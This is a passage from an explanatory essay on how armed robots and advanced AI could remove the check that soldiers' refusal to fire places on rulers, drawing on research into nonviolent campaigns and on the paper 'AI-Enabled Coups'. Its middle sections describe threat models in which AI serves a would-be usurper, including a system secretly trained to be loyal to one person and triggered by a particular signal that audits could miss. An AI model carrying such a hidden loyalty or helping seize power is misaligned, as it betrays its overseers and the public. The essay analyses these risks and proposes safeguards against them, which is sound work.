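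### When soldiers refuse orders

In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused to shoot at crowds demanding that Slobodan Milošević leave power. Stephan and Chenoweth found that large-scale refusals and desertions in the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chance of success. These occurred in about 52% of successful non-violent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones, so many campaigns succeeded without them. Despite this difference between the two kinds of campaign, the study found no significant evidence that non-violence itself makes soldiers more likely to refuse.

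Automation could make soldiers' refusal to fire on a crowd matter much less. Suppose a ruler has 20,000 soldiers, and only 400 of them would fire. Those 400 could not hold a capital city by themselves, but if each could direct 50 armed robots, they would control 20,000 machines.

Remote control might also make each operator more willing to shoot. Onken and colleagues cite the military writer Dave Grossman's argument that most men are very reluctant to kill at close range but much less reluctant to fire missiles or drop bombs. Historians dispute some of the wartime figures behind that argument.

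So far, rulers have used new technology to help their security forces, not to replace them.

| Technology | What has happened | What is still a projection |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Moscow police used facial recognition to find a man who had protested alone in 2019 | Software that identifies most organisers and disloyal officers before they act |
| Machines against crowds | Israeli drones with human operators dropped tear gas on protesters at the Gaza border in 2018 | Robots that let a few hundred people control a capital |
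| Seizing power | No one has yet staged a coup in which AI replaced the soldiers | AI that plans a coup and carries it out |

### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy, if the AI surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Today, even a dictator depends on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to help.

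In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag lawmakers out. Within hours, parliament voted to end martial law. An AI-controlled force loyal to the president might have emptied the building before the vote.

That kind of open loyalty to one leader is the simplest of the three dangers Davidson and colleagues describe. The second is secret loyalty. Someone at an AI company could train a system to serve them while it appears to work normally, and the armed forces might then buy it and put it in charge of their weapons. The third is exclusive access, in which a few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

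Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several independent parties. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading companies more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

Each of these safeguards has a weakness. An audit may miss a secret loyalty that only a particular signal triggers. Sharing powerful systems makes it harder for a few people to monopolise them but easier for terrorists to get them. Having several suppliers helps only if a plotter would need all of them. If each of three suppliers has an independent 10% chance of hiding a secret loyalty, the chance that all three do is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one does is about 27%. A government would therefore need to ensure that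 no supplier's system could seize power on its own.

### Machines still need people, and protesters have tools too

Armed robots need fuel, spare parts, ammunition and people to repair them. Technicians and the staff of power stations, ports and banks can refuse to work, just as soldiers can refuse to shoot. In February 2020, striking hospital workers in Hong Kong helped force the government to close all but three of its border crossings with mainland China. Armed robots could disperse a crowd but could not replace striking nurses. The threat of a strike would offer protection only as long as the government needed human workers, and a plotter could prepare by stockpiling supplies.

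A coup plotter would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who used AI to seize power would have few people left to keep the AI in check. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but not one who was overconfident or about to lose power anyway.

AI may also help protesters. A small organisation could use it to translate leaflets, plan a strike or document police violence. Movements that find other ways to communicate may keep going even when a government shuts down the internet, according to an interview in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Histories of Violence*. But in Chenoweth's account, social media made protesters easier to watch as well as bringing them together quickly, and AI could do the same. Harvard's Ash Center is studying how AI affects pro-democracy movements, but there is not yet a good measure of whether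 governments or protesters gain more.

Engineers could also design the machines to refuse certain orders, as with the law-following AI agents proposed for governments. A robot that would not fire on peaceful crowds, whoever gave the order, could be more dependable than a frightened conscript. But the ruler must not be able to retrain it, so a court, parliament or outside body would have to share control of its software.

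When rebels hand in their weapons under a peace agreement, part of their safety comes from the chance that ordinary soldiers would refuse to massacre them. If the government's robots could do the killing instead, the rebels would need a stronger outside guarantee before they disarmed.
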